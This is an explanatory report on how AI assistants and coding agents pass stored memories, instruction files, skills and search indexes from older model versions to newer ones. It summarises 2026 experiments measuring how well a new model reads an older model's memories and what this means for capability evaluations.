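# Evaluating new AI model versions that inherit memory and skills from earlier models

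## What stays in place when the model in a product is replaced?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code run on large language models that their makers replace several times a year. Much of the rest of the product stays in place. Someone who has used ChatGPT since 2024 may have an account full of remembered preferences and old conversations. A software team that works with a coding agent has instruction files, notes and written procedures alongside its code. A new model inherits this material without having written any of it. Its maker will have tested it before release, but perhaps only without such material, and the model may behave differently when it reads it.

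### Model, harness and stored state

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Using the model does not change them, so it keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. The next conversation starts from the same weights plus whatever text the product supplies, called the context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the documentation for memory in Claude Code, opens by saying that each session "begins with a fresh context window".

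In a product that seems to remember, the software around the model therefore handles the memory. This software, called the harness, gives the model tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. It assembles the context and passes it to the model. If the model outputs a request to read a file or run a test, the harness does so, returns the result, and repeats the cycle until the task is over. It also saves text to a disk or database and loads it again in later sessions. The user's request may be a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), skills, instruction files and memory among the other parts.

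Inherited state is everything stored outside the weights that passes from an earlier model to the new one. It stays in place because nearly all of it is ordinary text, which any language model can read. A note that the office closes early on Fridays works as well for the next model as for the one that wrote it. A company changes models by pointing the harness at different weights, and it has no technical need to change the notes.

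ChatGPT replaces its models quickly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-5.2 left the product on 12 June 2026, and its existing conversations continued with the corresponding GPT-5.5 models. The same happened to GPT-4.5 two weeks later. OpenAI generally keeps a model available for 90 days after its successor comes out. An updated GPT-5.6 followed in August and GPT-6 in October, and neither announcement mentions a memory reset. Since June, paying users on phones have been able to choose a different model for a single message, so two models may well read the same account's memories on the same day.

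Stored state seems more at risk when a company withdraws a whole product. OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working in August 2026 and warned users that bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history would not transfer automatically. Users kept their ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI stores separately.

### The kinds of inherited state

**User memories.** A memory store holds saved facts, notes or past conversations that a product feeds back to the model in later sessions. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory, describes how that memory has changed. In April 2024 it was a list of saved items, which went stale. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes memories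 from past chats without any request. The system that began rolling out on 4 June 2026 uses a much-expanded version of that process and updates memories as time passes. After the trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

Software writes most of this store, and the user edits it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a memory summary where users can type corrections or mark topics that ChatGPT should not mention again. The summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. Deleting remembered information does not delete the chats it came from, and ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user later turns memory back on. Saved memories in the 2024 style are a separate store, still available to some users as a legacy option. Custom instructions are also separate, and the user writes them.

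Because the process constantly rewrites memories, its newer text should gradually replace the old model's wording after an upgrade. OpenAI does not name the model that runs the process, so outsiders cannot tell how long a user's memories remain an older model's work.

Claude Code also has a memory store, called auto memory, but it is updated differently. It holds notes that Claude writes for itself about build commands, debugging, code style and the user's corrections. The notes are plain text files on the user's machine, with one folder per code repository. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of a main file called MEMORY.md, and Claude opens the more detailed files when a task requires them. The user can edit or delete any of the notes. The documentation describes no background process that revises old notes, so they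 presumably stay the same unless the user or the model changes them during a session.

An **instruction file** is a text file of standing instructions for a project, loaded at the start of work. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and many other coding agents use a shared format called AGENTS.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted AGENTS.md, according to its home page. A typical file gives the commands for building and testing the software, the preferred code style and any security warnings. Each part of a large project can have its own file, and OpenAI's main repository had 88 when the page's maintainers counted.

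People nominally write these files, but Claude Code can generate a first draft from the code, so a model wrote some of the lines, even though the user approved them. Upgrading the model does not change the files. They are often under version control with the code. A company's IT department can also install one on every machine, and individual users cannot switch it off.

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to add a line to their instruction file when "Claude makes the same mistake a second time". After a year, the file is partly a list of one model's repeated mistakes. The next model may not make those mistakes, but it still reads the corrections. It isn't bound by them, since Claude Code supplies the file as context and does not enforce it, but the file is written for the model to follow.

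A **skill** is a reusable written procedure, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A collection of skills is called a skill library. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format in which each skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which begins with the skill's name and description. At startup the agent sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If one seems to fit the task, the agent reads the full instructions, then opens further files or runs the bundled scripts as needed. Anthropic's example is a skill for filling in PDF forms, which includes a script that extracts every field from a document so that the model does not have to find them by reading.

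Anyone can write a skill, including a model. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill while it works on a task, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. On the Mac, OpenAI's coding product Codex can turn a user's demonstration of a workflow into a skill.

The folders stay the same after an upgrade, but the new model may use them differently. It chooses which skills to open based on a name and a sentence or two of description, and it may skip one that its predecessor used daily. The model that reads a skill may also come from a different company than the model that wrote it. Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard in December 2025, and Agent Skills, the standard's home page, advertises that a skill built once will work in any compatible agent. In October 2026 the Agentic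 AI Foundation (2026), an industry body that already looked after AGENTS.md, announced that it had taken on Agent Skills as well.

**Conversation history** stays in place. It is the raw record of past chats, containing the user's messages and the replies of whichever model was answering at the time. Someone who reopened a GPT-5.2 conversation after 12 June 2026 got the next answer from GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.2's earlier answers still in the context. Any mistakes in those answers also remained, where GPT-5.5's own previous replies would normally be.

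**The search index.** Years of conversation do not fit into one context, so a product needs a way to find the relevant parts. A common method uses a second, smaller model, called an embedding model, to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The harness converts the new request the same way and fetches the passages with the closest lists. Software computes the index from the history. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference from past chats, and ChatGPT looks for relevant material only when that is likely to improve the answer. OpenAI's help page does not explain how the lookup works.

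If a product uses embeddings, a new chat model can keep using the old index. But if the company replaces the embedding model, it has to recompute the index from the original text, because numbers from two embedding models are not comparable. Claude Code instead uses MEMORY.md, an index that Claude writes in plain language to keep track of what it has stored where. If an older model described a file badly there, a newer model may never open that file.

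### Moving memories between companies

A user can move memories from one company's assistant to another's, which changes both the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt to paste into the old assistant, requesting every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. Two models therefore process the text, since the old assistant writes the list and Claude decides what to keep. Claude will probably lose some information, because its memory focuses on work and may drop personal details. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that imports do not always succeed.

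Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar exchange of prompts for the Gemini assistant. Users can also upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, in files of up to five gigabytes, and continue the old conversations with Gemini.

### One project through a model change

Suppose a ferry company keeps the code for its booking website in one repository, and its developer, Ines, works on it with a coding agent. The agent runs on model A until June, when the vendor replaces A with model B. The writer of a piece of state is the model or person that produced it, and the reader is the model that later uses it.

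| When | What happens | Writer | Reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Model A drafts an instruction file. Ines adds "run all tests after every change" because A has twice skipped them. | A and Ines | A |
| March | A saves a note that the payment tests need a local database running. | A | A |
| April | The bank's test server is down for a week. A saves a note that failures in the refund test are harmless. | A | A |
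| May | Ines asks A to record the steps for publishing a new version as a skill, with a script. | A | A |
| June, first session after the upgrade | The harness loads the instruction file, the notes, and the skill's name and description. | A and Ines | B |
| July | B adds a note about the new timetable format and leaves the older notes alone. | B | B |
| The following year | Model C replaces B and receives the whole collection. | A, B and Ines | C |

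B starts with information about the local database, which may save it half an hour of troubleshooting. It also inherits a note to disregard the refund test, which was good advice for one week in April. B was not in use that week, and the note includes neither the reason for the advice nor an expiry date.

Suppose the vendor wants to test B on 100 tasks from the ferry site. In a cold-start test, the model begins with no accumulated memory or skills, so the tester removes the notes and the publishing skill. The tester can leave the instruction file in or take it out, but should report which. In a warm-start test, the model begins with accumulated memory or skills. OpenAI describes warm-start evaluations for ChatGPT, with prompts that the model can answer correctly only if it uses facts about the user from earlier chats. These evaluations compare the memory systems of 2024, 2025 and 2026. OpenAI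 does not use them to show how a new model handles an old model's memories.

In a warm-start test, B edits its notes as it works, so by the fiftieth task it would be reading different notes from those it had at the first, and in a second run the notes would change differently. The usual remedy would be a frozen store, which the model can read but not change during the test, so that every trial uses the same content. For the ferry site, that means a read-only copy of the notes as they were on the morning of the upgrade.

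One more score to collect is B's own-store score, which it gets when it reads state it wrote itself, for example after working through the spring's tasks from an empty notes folder. Suppose B completes 60 of the 100 tasks from a cold start, 75 with its own notes and 66 with A's. A's notes then help B, but less than its own do. If B completed only 52 with A's notes, they would lower its score by eight. The cold-start score is 60 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether A's notes help or hurt B.

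### What a claim of inability rests on

The ferry company worries that B will do the work badly, but for some abilities the concern is that a model will be too capable. Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, or break into a computer network unaided. If the model fails, the developer can use the failure to justify the release. An inability claim is a claim that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, used to justify releasing it.

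Testers can't observe an inability directly. They observe that a model failed certain tasks, with certain tools, in a certain number of attempts, and a different set-up might have produced a success. How much a failure shows therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and harness, to bring out the most a model can do. A failure after weak elicitation shows very little. Even after strong elicitation, it is decent evidence only about the set-up tested and any that are no more helpful. Readers need to know the set-up to judge how much a failure proves, so an inability claim normally rests on tests of one model in a stated configuration. A user's notes and skills are part of the configuration in which the model later works, but cold-start tests don't include them.

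A cold-start result can then mislead in two opposite directions. It may understate what the new model can do in the product, because inherited state can raise performance. Suppose B fails a long intrusion exercise because it always gets stuck at the same step, and some customer's skill library contains a working script for that step. With the library, B might finish the exercise. The claim that B can't finish it would then be too strong for that customer's product, even though every test behind the claim was sound.

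Inherited state may also lower performance. B runs the refund test faithfully in the vendor's clean environment, but on Ines's machine it ignores a real failure because of a note from April. Anthropic now advises users to trim instructions written for older models. This kind of error undermines a claim that B reliably checks its own work. It doesn't affect a claim that B is unable to do something dangerous, since a model that does worse in use than in testing still can't do it.

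## Can a new model use the memories an older one wrote?

A new model can mostly use an older model's memories to recall facts and events. It seems to read the older model's notes about as well as its own, and its wrong answers usually occur because the older model never wrote the fact down. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change which model writes the memory store and keep the reader the same. The most detailed experiment used two small models and found a large loss in one storage format. Studies from November 2026 with stronger models mostly find losses of a point or two.

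### One history, two writers

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) uses 48 synthetic histories generated from scripts, with random codes in place of names and values. Each history comes with 160 questions about direct facts, changes over time, contradictions, aliases and facts that have to be linked in several steps. Because the codes are random, a model can't know an answer from its training, and its chance of guessing one is effectively zero. A program checks for the exact code, so no second model is needed as a judge.

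Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each served as writer and as reader. The experiment stored every history in four formats:

- The full transcript, which the reader goes through from start to finish for every question.
- Searchable chunks of about 512 characters. An embedding model ranks them against the question and the reader gets the top eight.
- Notes, which the writer composes in its own words, up to 128 kibibytes per history.
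- Fixed-schema records, where the writer fills in blanks such as "project A, deadline, ___". The schema sets the names of the relations, so both models produce records of the same shape.

A model decides what goes into the notes and records. The transcript and chunks keep the original text whichever model is used, so they serve as controls.

To measure a swap, Goyal and Ray compare a reader's score on the inherited store with its own-store score. They call the result retained performance:

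retained performance = (score on the inherited store − chance) ÷ (own-store score − chance)

A ratio of 1 means that the reader performs as well with the inherited store as with one it wrote itself, and 0.8 means that it performs four fifths as well. A ratio above 1 means that it performs better with the inherited store.

The swap barely changed the scores on records but greatly changed the scores on notes. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

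| Format | Reader | Own store | Other model's store | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 points |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.1 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 points |

With the full transcript, Llama answered 71% of the questions and Qwen 91%, so the records beat even the full transcript. This is partly because Goyal and Ray took the schema from the same event fields that generated the histories, so it had a slot for the kinds of fact that the questions ask about. The reader also searches records differently from how it reads notes. Real users would eventually mention a fact that a schema's designers hadn't planned for.

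With notes, Qwen keeps about 72% of its own-store performance when it inherits from Llama, while Llama reaches about 126% when it inherits from Qwen. The two figures average 99%, which hides the loss in one direction. One of the four tests that Goyal and Ray fixed before collecting their main results used such an average to check whether inheriting notes caused a loss of more than five points. It did not find a loss that large. The estimate was −1.47 points, meaning that inherited notes did marginally better. But a company upgrades in only one direction, and if it moves from Llama to Qwen, it loses more than a quarter of the answers Qwen could have given from its own notes.

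Sorting the scores by writer helps explain the asymmetry. Both readers score about 47% on Qwen's notes, but 38% and 34% on Llama's, so Qwen's notes are better for either reader. On average, models score 42.4% with their own notes and 40.7% with inherited ones, so any advantage from reading their own notes is less than two points.

An earlier calibration run was consistent with this. With a cap of 160 kibibytes, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the passages needed to answer the questions, while Llama's longer notes kept 64.5%. Goyal and Ray had planned to require 90% coverage, but none of the note-writing set-ups they tried reached it, and they lowered the requirement to 60%.

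The ratio's denominator depends on how well the new model writes its own memories, so a model that takes poor notes will make almost any inheritance look good. Llama's 126% partly reflects how little Llama had saved in its own notes.

### Where the facts go missing

A model answering from stored memories could get a question wrong for three reasons. The model that wrote the memories may have left the fact out, the search may have failed to find it, or the model reading the memories may have received the fact and still answered incorrectly. Goyal and Ray separate these causes by giving the reading model more and more help.

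The reader first answers in the normal way. It then answers again with the exact stored item that should contain the answer. Any rise in its score is the loss from retrieval, because the item was in memory but the search hadn't returned it. Next, the reader gets the original event from the history. Any further rise is the loss from writing, because the stored item must have lacked something that the event contained. The remaining gap to 100% is attributed to the reader and the difficulty of the questions.

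When results are pooled across both writers and both readers, the normal score with notes is 58.4 points below perfect. Writing the notes accounts for 46.7 of those points, or about 80%, and retrieval accounts for 3.6, leaving 8.1. When Qwen reads Llama's notes, writing accounts for 89% of the gap.

With chunks, by contrast, retrieval accounts for 36.4 points of the 45.0-point deficit, or 81%, and storage for only half a point. The search delivered the right evidence only about 60% of the time, but the two readers scored between 88% and 95% when given the correct chunks. The search was basic, ranking once by similarity, and a better one would presumably recover much of the loss. Goyal and Ray call the method a diagnosis and don't claim that it proves causation. They left records out of the analysis because readers did worse with isolated records than when searching them in their usual way.

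To test whether the style of the notes makes their facts hard for a new model to use, Goyal and Ray had each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style. Qwen's rewriting lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Llama's lowered it by 4.2, although Llama rewrote only 42% of the notes it was given and dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. The test was incomplete, but it gave no evidence that style was the problem.

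### A half-finished search index

An upgrade may also replace the embedding model used for search. Goyal and Ray moved the chunks from version 1.0 of the embedding model bge-large-en to version 1.5. The readers answered 42.6% of the questions with the old index and 54.5% after a full rebuild, a gain of 11.90 points. Converting only half of the chunks produced a gain of 4.96 points.

Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepts the mixture without an error. Because the agent keeps running, a team could easily believe it had finished the job, even though the agent finds the right passage less often than it should.

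The comparison makes mixing look somewhat worse than it is. Migrating half the index might be expected to bring half the gain, or 5.95 points, and the mixed index fell about one point short of that. But these two versions are closely related, with a similarity of 0.904 between their vectors (1 means identical). An index that combined unrelated embedding models would probably do worse. Goyal and Ray recommend building the new index separately and switching over when it is complete, or at least keeping the two sets of vectors apart. A full rebuild cost about a cent per history, so there's little reason to stop halfway.

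### Repairing old notes

If the inherited notes are poor, the new model could try to improve them. Goyal and Ray tested two kinds of repair at three budgets, with a target of 90% of the score that the new model gets with a store built for it. The new model either worked from the old notes alone or could also go back to the original history.

Rewriting the notes without the history did not reach the target in any of the 48 cases in either direction. With the history, Qwen reached it in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama reached it in none because every attempt hit the output length limit before the rewrite was complete, though a higher limit might have changed that. On average, rewriting with the history scored 8.9 points higher than rewriting from the notes alone, above the five-point threshold fixed in advance.

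Rewriting from the notes unsurprisingly failed where the facts were missing. *MIGRO* (2026), which describes a memory system meant to outlast the models that use it, includes a short proof that a more capable model can't reliably recover missing facts. Suppose a project's budget was 17 at first and is now 19, and the model writing the memory kept only the 19. A project whose budget started at 18 and is now 19 would leave the same store. A model with only that store can't tell the two projects apart, so however capable it is, it can't be sure of giving the right first budget for both.

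The failure in the other direction needs a different explanation, because Llama already scored higher on Qwen's notes than on its own. Those notes needed no repair, yet Llama's rewrites fell short of the target every time. Llama most likely damaged good notes by rewriting them, as it had in the test of style, though the comparison is rough because the repair runs had their own budgets. A team that asks a new model to tidy up its predecessor's notes runs the same risk.

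*Rosetta Memory* (2026), a system that adapts stored memories to whichever model will read them, had similar problems. Sometimes the memory it inherited was already incomplete. Other times it copied an earlier model's final answer instead of keeping the evidence, or compressed the evidence so much that it lost a linking fact that weaker models needed. These are individual cases from development, with no count of how often each occurred.

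The other formats were much easier to repair. Rebuilding the index worked in all 96 cases, and rebuilding the records in the shared schema reached the 90% target in all 96, at almost no cost. Keeping the original history is the obvious safeguard for notes, but it means keeping a complete record of someone's conversations, which brings privacy and deletion duties that a short summary partly avoids.

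### Stronger models and larger tests

The 13-point loss may not apply to a product in late 2026. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models of similar size from different companies, so switching between them only loosely resembles an upgrade. The facts were scripted, and every history was short enough for either model to read in full. An assistant with a much stronger model and years of conversations might do better or worse.

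*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested all 25 pairings of five writers and five readers on LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations with 1,540 questions about them. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 5.0 and Opus 5.5 as well as the weaker GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. The writer processes one session at a time and records each fact with the context needed to understand it. A later step returns to the original dialogue and collects information from different sessions about the same person or project.

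Changing which model wrote the memories moved accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.1 points for changing which model read them. Opus 5.5 scored 93.57% with memories written by Qwen3.5-27B and 93.96% with its own, so it retained more than 99% of its performance. A test of a simpler version of the system, which leaves out the later step, is closer to an upgrade within one company. In that test, Opus 5.5 scored 91.9% with Sonnet 5.0's memories and 92.3% with its own, a difference of about seven questions.

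This reverses the pattern in the smaller experiment, where the results depended almost entirely on the writer, plausibly because all five writers here record nearly everything needed to answer the questions, so only the readers differ. The method may matter as much as the models, since a writer that handles one fact at a time is less likely to leave things out than one told to compress a whole history. The test was also easier to do well on. A language model judged the answers, and some readers may have seen parts of LoCoMo in training because it has been public since 2024, a problem that random codes avoid.

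In a second LoCoMo study, *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found similar results. They had three models each build a memory of linked documents, then froze each memory and gave it to four models to read. All twelve pairings scored between 90.1% and 93.3%. Two of the three models that wrote memories scored higher with other models' memories than with their own. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, scored 91.2% with its own and 92.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna's.

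Every summary in these documents links to the original messages, which the model reading it can open. When Fu and colleagues blocked access to the originals, GPT-6 Luna's score using a memory it had written itself fell from 89.0% to 80.3%. Blocking the summaries and leaving the originals lowered its score by only about three points. So even a strong writer leaves things out, and these memories may pass so easily between models partly because the reader can check them against the originals. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the test with a reader that had inherited its memory from another model.

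*MIGRO* comes closest to the sequence of a real upgrade. It tests a memory store written with the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on readers of 8, 14 and 32 billion weights in turn. For MIGRO and two existing memory systems, Mem0 and PlugMem, the table compares each reader's score using the inherited store with its score using a store built for it. The scores are out of 100, on a larger set of LoCoMo questions with a stricter measure.

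| Reader | Mem0: own / inherited | PlugMem: own / inherited | MIGRO: own / inherited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 54.9 / 53.2 | 34.9 / 44.4 | 55.7 / 55.5 |
| 14 billion | 54.4 / 57.1 | 40.1 / 46.1 | 60.3 / 60.4 |
| 32 billion | 57.2 / 57.2 | 44.7 / 49.2 | 61.8 / 62.3 |

*MIGRO* gives error margins for some scores like these, of about two points either way, so most of the differences mean little. But with PlugMem, the larger models did clearly better with the small model's store than with their own, so a larger model doesn't necessarily write better memories. The smallest of the four models is a later revision than the others, which may matter because moving from it to a larger model is an upgrade in size but not in date.

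Using a stronger model to write the memories does not always help either. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) kept a Llama model as the reader and replaced the Llama writer with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a system that writes summaries, the share of arithmetic cases in which the reader recovered what it needed rose from 0.38 to 0.88. For a system that extracts separate facts, that share fell from 0.25 to 0.12, and invented figures per memory rose from 25.6 to 32.4. The comparison covers only 24 cases over eight problems. Still, keeping the source was the only remedy that worked for both systems and with both writers.

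### When the new model takes over the writing

In the cases so far, the old memories stayed unchanged. But ChatGPT's background process keeps rewriting its stored memories, and after an upgrade a new model may well take over this job. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model writing the memories changes. It used twelve-month synthetic lives made up of e-mails, messages, calendar entries, contacts, tasks and notes. Each memory held 48 items. Most were plain facts, such as an employer or a home city. Six were values worked out from the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean anyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in recent weeks.

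They switched the writer to a model of the same size, a larger one and a smaller one, and each time at least 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Of the 41 items that failed, 32 were worked out from definitions, though such items make up only an eighth of the memory. These items are also the hardest to recalculate, because the model has to find and count many records. When the underlying facts changed, four open models with 8 to 20 billion weights recalculated at most a quarter of them correctly.

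Stronger models do much better here too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recalculated 92% of the changed values correctly when it could see every relevant record, but only 50% when it worked from a selection of them. Plain facts therefore seem fairly safe when a new model takes over, but a total or list that an earlier model worked out correctly is less safe if the new model redoes it from incomplete records.

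### Can an inherited memory be worse than none?

In the experiment with random codes, a reader without a memory scores close to zero, so even Qwen's 34% on Llama's notes is far better than having no notes. The 13-point loss is relative to notes that Qwen might have written itself.

Another model's memories can help little or even hurt when a model could have managed on its own. *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied memories containing problem-solving advice that a model distils from its own attempts. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights received advice from the 32-billion-weight version. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the smaller model solved 52.2% without any memory, 60.0% with its own and 50.6% with the larger model's. On the programming exercises of HumanEval, the larger model's advice lowered its score from 42.7% to 34.1%. On two easier sets, the same advice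 raised its score by about a point.

The HumanEval figure is uncertain because the benchmark has only 164 exercises and the score without memory varied by about five points between runs. The Llama-3-8B results are clearer. With advice from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score fell from 27.4% to 18.8% on MATH500 and from 73.0% to 56.6% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. But advice that Llama-3-8B wrote itself also lowered its GSM8K score, to 63.2%, so some of the harm came from having such advice at all, regardless of which model wrote it.

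Chang and colleagues think that advice distilled from one model mixes what the task requires with that model's own habits. They therefore compare two models' attempts at the same problem and keep only the rules that separate the better attempt from the worse. With this memory, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 67.0% on MATH500 and Llama reached 42.4%, both well above their scores without memory.

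In these tests of direct sharing, a stronger model always passed advice to a weaker one. In an upgrade, the stronger model is usually the one receiving advice, but Chang and colleagues did not report how the 32-billion-weight model performs with advice written only by a smaller one.

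## How much does a stronger model gain from a weaker model's skills?

Several experiments from 2026 gave a stronger model the memories or skills built up under a weaker one, as happens in most upgrades. The stronger model usually improved, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points, but in most comparisons it did even better with its own memories or skills. The gains rarely came from the weaker model alone. In the studies with the clearest gains, it had help from verified answers or from a separate agent that wrote the skills.

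### Swapping memories at a simulated bank

The most direct test is *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which uses 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. GPT-5.2 plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the right state. Even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best models complete only about 40% of the tasks.

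The open-weight Mistral Large and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted every task four times without memory, then four times while building a memory store. After each attempt in the second set, the model wrote a rule for what action to take when a customer is in a particular situation. If the attempt had failed, the harness first showed the model the correct sequence of actions. Tablan and colleagues then froze both stores and gave each to the other model for four more attempts per task.

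| Reader | No memory | Other model's store | Gain in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | +6.6 (1.8 to 11.9) |
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | +22.4 (16.0 to 28.9) |

Without memory, Sonnet succeeds almost four times as often as Mistral, but it still benefits from Mistral's notes. Its gain is much smaller than Mistral's, partly because Mistral's store contained less that could help it. Tablan and colleagues identified the tasks that each reader never solved in four attempts without memory but that the writer solved at least once while building its store. There are 49 such tasks when Mistral reads Sonnet's store and only 7 when Sonnet reads Mistral's.

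On these tasks Mistral succeeded in 61 of 196 attempts, or 31.1%, and Sonnet in 9 of 28, or 32.1%. Tablan and colleagues conclude that knowledge transfers about equally well in both directions. But Sonnet's rate comes from seven tasks and its 95% interval runs from 5% to 62.5%, so the true rates could be far apart.

Both readers scored zero on their group of tasks without memory, which makes the group's share of the overall gain easy to calculate:

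contribution = tasks in the group × success rate in the group ÷ 97

For Sonnet this is 7 × 0.321 ÷ 97 = 0.023, about a third of its gain of 0.066. For Mistral it is 49 × 0.311 ÷ 97 = 0.157, about 70% of its gain of 0.224.

The published results of every attempt show that Sonnet had about 26 more successes in 388 attempts with Mistral's notes than without memory. Nine were on the seven tasks. Another 14 were on tasks that Sonnet had never solved without memory and Mistral had never solved even with corrections. The remaining three or so were on tasks that Sonnet sometimes solved without memory.

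Some of those 14 successes were probably luck, since a model that fails a task four times may still have a small chance of solving it. Sonnet failed 57 tasks four times each without memory. In its own run with memory, it solved 4 of them (7%) on the first attempt, before it had written any notes about them. That is the same rate as 14 successes in 200 attempts. This kind of luck doesn't explain the overall gain of 6.6 points, because that figure covers all 97 tasks, not just the ones Sonnet had failed.

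Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system in the experiment. They have released their data and code, but ran each condition only once. The readers also faced the same 97 tasks that the notes were about, although the simulated customer phrased things differently each time. The experiment therefore measures how much inherited notes help when the same requests recur, and doesn't test new kinds of request.

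### One skill package for several models

Recuris is a harness that combines skills with a running checklist of what the agent still has to do. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, built a package for it from the failures of Doubao-2.0-Pro, which they chose because it was mid-sized. The package contains skills, a checklist format, rules for when to show the agent a skill, and checks that a job is really finished. They then gave the package, unchanged, to other models.

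The table shows results on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, for 114 customer-service tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each model attempted every task four times. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Shop, no package | Gain in points | Airline, no package | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 58.1% | +23.3 | 75.5% | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | +17.8 (11.8 to 23.9) | 79.0% | +7.0 (1.5 to 13.0) |
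| Claude Opus 5 | 72.4% | +15.6 (11.0 to 20.4) | 89.5% | +1.0 (−3.0 to 4.0) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.5% | +4.8 (−0.2 to 10.1) | 86.5% | −1.5 (−5.5 to 2.0) |

Opus 5 is clearly stronger than Doubao on the shop tasks, and it gains 15.6 points from a package built on Doubao's mistakes. On the airline tasks it gains about one point, which could easily be chance. It already completes nearly 90% of those tasks, so there are few failures left to fix. But room for improvement doesn't fully explain the gains, because Gemini 3.7 Flash starts from almost the same score as Opus on the shop tasks and gains less than a third as much.

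The shop figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues used 28 of the 114 tasks to build and screen the package. On the other 86, Doubao scored 9 to 17 points higher with the versions of the package it actually used than with an empty package.

Most of the benefit also seems to come from the checklist. When Yu and colleagues tested the parts of the package separately on Doubao, the skills alone added 2.0 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 7.9. The checklist alone added 23.9, and the two together added 25.4. Without the package, Doubao often agreed on an action with the customer but never carried it out. In conversations that required a change to the database, it made no changes 42% of the time, compared with 16% with the package. This breakdown covers only Doubao, so Opus may have gained for other reasons.

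### Did the weaker model really write it?

In the banking experiment, Mistral chose the wording of its notes, but much of their content came from the corrections. Its instructions were to copy the correct actions exactly, and the harness rejected any rule that left out an important detail, such as a product name or an amount. Mistral mainly contributed the description of when each rule applied.

A model can write useful notes about a task it cannot solve itself. Sonnet failed one task in all twelve attempts: four without memory, four while building its own store and four with Mistral's notes. Mistral solved the same task in all four attempts when it read Sonnet's store. Sonnet had never found the solution, so the useful part of its note almost certainly came from the correction.

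Tablan and colleagues also tested Mistral without corrections, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. Its average success rate with memory was 10.3%, compared with 17.0% when it received corrections. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 5 with this weaker feedback and 22 with corrections. They didn't give Sonnet the memory store built from the weaker feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much Sonnet would gain from lessons Mistral had worked out for itself.

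In Recuris, a separate agent diagnosed Doubao's failures and wrote the shop and airline packages. Yu and colleagues built this agent on Claude Code but don't name the model it used, which may well have been stronger than Doubao. When they rebuilt the agent on DeepSeek Harness, Doubao's score with the new package was within 1.5 points of its score with the old one. This suggests that the choice of writer wasn't critical, but it doesn't show that Doubao could have done the agent's work itself.

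SkillFlow, a set of 166 mostly office tasks, may be a better example. Without skills, Qwen3.6-27B completed 42.2% of the tasks and Doubao completed 34.6%. Doubao's skills raised Qwen's score by 16.6 points. According to the paper's appendix, the agent wrote its own skills from its attempts and the grading rubric, but the main text describes the separate agent as the writer for every benchmark, so the authorship is uncertain. Yu and colleagues also selected the skills on the same tasks they used for the test.

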